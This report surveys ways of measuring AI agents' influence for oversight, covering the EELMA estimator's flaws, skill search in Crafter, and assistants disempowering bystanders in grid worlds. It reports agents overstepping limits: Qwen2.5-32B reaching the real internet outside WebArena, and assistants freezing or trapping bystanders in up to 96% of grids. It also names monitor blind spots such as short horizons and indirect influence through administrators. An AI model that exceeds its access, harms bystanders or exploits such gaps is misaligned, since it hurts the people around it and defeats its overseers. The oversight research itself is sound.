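The negative score can't be correct, because an action's average score over everything that can follow it is a relative entropy, which is never below zero. A single result can score below zero. On Panel B, outcome 2 is less likely after button 1 than after a random press, so it scores log₂(1/6 ÷ 1/4) = −0.58 bits when it follows button 1, but the average for button 1 is 0.21 bits. The scores for invalid entries are therefore probably too low by at least 0.127 bits on average, which is more than the 0.09-bit difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini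 on WebArena's GitLab tasks.

The developers blame limited data and the approximation itself. The way EELMA normalises its scores is a likely source of error. In training, the network only has to score the right future above the others in the batch, so adding the same amount to every score for a given state and action doesn't change the training objective. EELMA then subtracts one raw score from another, and any such amount stays in the result. Comparisons between actions would still be valid if the amount were the same for every state and action, but the objective doesn't ensure this, so part of the gap between valid and invalid passwords could be an artefact. Subtracting the logarithm of the average exponentiated score over many possible futures removes the extra amount. Ji and colleagues make a correction of this kind in their own estimator.

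A deeper problem is that the score would be low for habitual actions even if the estimates were exact. The score compares what follows an action with what usually follows that state, and the usual future already includes the agent's habits. If an agent takes an action with probability p, the action can score at most log₂(1/p). An agent that typed the right password 95% of the time could score at most 0.07 bits for doing so. An alarm based on this score would react far more strongly to an agent that rarely gets in than to one that always does.

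### Searching for what an agent could do

An overseer who wants a higher floor can search for influence instead of waiting for the agent to show it. The algorithm in *Scaling Empowered Agents* does this by training a set of skills, each of which is a policy with its own label. A classifier sees where a skill started and where the agent was some time later, and guesses which skill it was. The more reliably it can guess, the more distinct the futures that the agent can bring about from that starting point. Ji and colleagues show that

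$$\text{estimate}\;\le\;\text{effective empowerment of the skills}\;\le\;\text{potential empowerment}.$$

The first inequality assumes exact values, but a learned estimate can be too high or too low. Still, the search can find abilities that the agent never uses in its ordinary work.

A second policy learns to move to states where the skills score highly. In one simulation, a four-legged robot shares an arena with a ball, and only the ball's position counts. Under the second policy, the robot walks to the ball and waits beside it. It then uses the skills to kick the ball in different directions. An overseer who tracked only the ball would see no change during the first stage, when the robot's potential empowerment was rising and its effective empowerment over the ball was zero.

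The method also works in Crafter, a much larger setting that is a simplified version of Minecraft. Without any reward from the game, the agent gathered materials, made tools and built shelters, unlocking 7 or 8 of the 22 achievements. The best earlier method that explored without rewards unlocked about 5.5.

Ji and colleagues had to choose carefully what to count. In Crafter they counted only the agent's inventory, because counting health would have rewarded the agent for learning to injure itself. When they counted all 42 of the robot's measurements, one version of the method learned tiny movements that the classifier could tell apart but that achieved nothing. A failed search doesn't prove that an agent lacks influence, because a better search might find skills it missed.

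### When helping one person disempowers another

An overseer may also need to know how an agent affects other people's influence. Yang and colleagues studied an assistant that helps a user while a bystander shares the same space. They say the assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less effective empowerment over the whole run than they would with a reference assistant.

The experiment used 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal and got a new one when they reached it. One type of assistant tried to maximise the user's empowerment, and another tried to help the user reach their current goal. The reference assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

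| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One stopped on the bystander's goal. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The clearest example is the 96% result, in which the assistant froze the bystander whenever they came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this, since its calculations assumed that the bystander would move at random.

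The middle of the range is less informative. If any loss counts, however small, an assistant that was no better or worse for bystanders than a random one would appear to disempower them in about half of the grids. Most of the figures between 43% and 61% are close to that. The baseline is a random assistant, which sometimes freezes people when it has the power to, so the 27% doesn't mean that bystanders were better off than with no assistant.

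Yang and colleagues argue that measures based on reachability can miss this kind of loss. If an assistant takes over a lift and runs it up and down on a fixed schedule, a bystander is in the same position as the person watching the clock. Every floor remains reachable, but the bystander's empowerment over the lift has dropped to zero. A measure that accounts for delay would reflect the longer wait, but not the bystander's loss of control over where the lift goes.

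The experiments test this advantage only in part. Effective empowerment is defined by how everyone actually behaves, but the estimator tries each of the bystander's possible first moves equally often and then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random for the rest of the three steps. It therefore measures how much room the bystander has in the positions that the assistant creates. It could miss an assistant that waited for each of the bystander's moves and then undid it.

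In a further test on 110 grids, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these grids. The new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals, however, so someone still has to decide how much the bystander's influence should count.

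### Reach and the tendency to use it

None of these measures shows whether an agent is inclined to seek influence. In the log-in study, the agent needed administrator access to do its job, and WebArena's instructions gave it the address of the page with the passwords. Logging in showed that it could follow those instructions. To test its inclination, researchers would have to give it a task it could finish without administrator access and count how often it took that access anyway.

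Reach and inclination also call for different evidence. One successful run can show that an agent is able to do something, but even many runs in which it doesn't do it only put an upper limit on how often it will. If an agent never misused its access in 182 independent runs, an overseer could be 95% confident that it misuses its access in fewer than 1.7% of runs. An agent that performs a thousand runs a day could then misuse its access more than a dozen times a day. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

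When the possible harm is severe, limiting what an agent can influence is more dependable than measuring what it is inclined to do. For example, an agent without the password to an account can't misuse the account, even if it wants to.

### Interpreting a high, low or rising reading

If the record is complete and the estimator is accurate, a high reading shows that the agent's choices affected what the overseer recorded. It doesn't show whether the effect was useful, harmful or intended. The Qwen models that invented tools had high readings, as would an agent that kept switching eight lamps on and off. The next step is to look at which actions produced the reading and what they changed.

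Wilson and colleagues argue that physical constraints suit agents with no empowerment, and that as empowerment rises, overseers must rely more on shaping what an agent wants. But their own maze suggests that physical constraints can also work on agents with high empowerment, since its traps reduce every agent to 0 bits, including one that has visited the cue and knows where everything is.

A low reading of an agent's influence is weak evidence that the agent is safe. The agent may be unable to affect anything, or it may be capable of many things but have settled on one course of action. It may also gain influence later, when someone adds a memory or a prompt that it now lacks. To tell these cases apart, the overseer has to vary the agent's tasks and settings or search for its skills directly.

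A rise in an agent's measured influence deserves attention, but it can have several causes. The agent may have gained access to something new, for example by logging in. It may also have received more varied tasks or become more erratic, or someone may have changed which parts of the environment the measure includes. Running the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks with the same settings would rule out most of the harmless explanations.

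Any estimate covers only a limited stretch of time. The Tower of Hanoi tests used a discount factor of 0.9, so a sampled future state had only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of being more than 100 steps ahead. If an agent scheduled a program to run next month, an estimate with that horizon would almost certainly miss it.

Calculations of potential empowerment also depend on the overseer's model of the world. An overseer whose model of WebArena contained only the copied websites would have calculated that the agents had no influence outside them, but Qwen2.5-32B repeatedly reached the real internet.

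Influence through other people is the hardest kind to detect. EELMA's developers say their measure doesn't capture an agent's indirect influence over what others believe and decide. For example, an agent might email an administrator to ask for wider access and get it three days later, but the agent's record would show only a sent message much like any other. Checking messages one at a time can also miss a gradual build-up of reliance, as in Oberman's model of an AI adviser. To detect it, an overseer would need to record what people do after reading the agent's messages and compare that with what they did before they had the agent.
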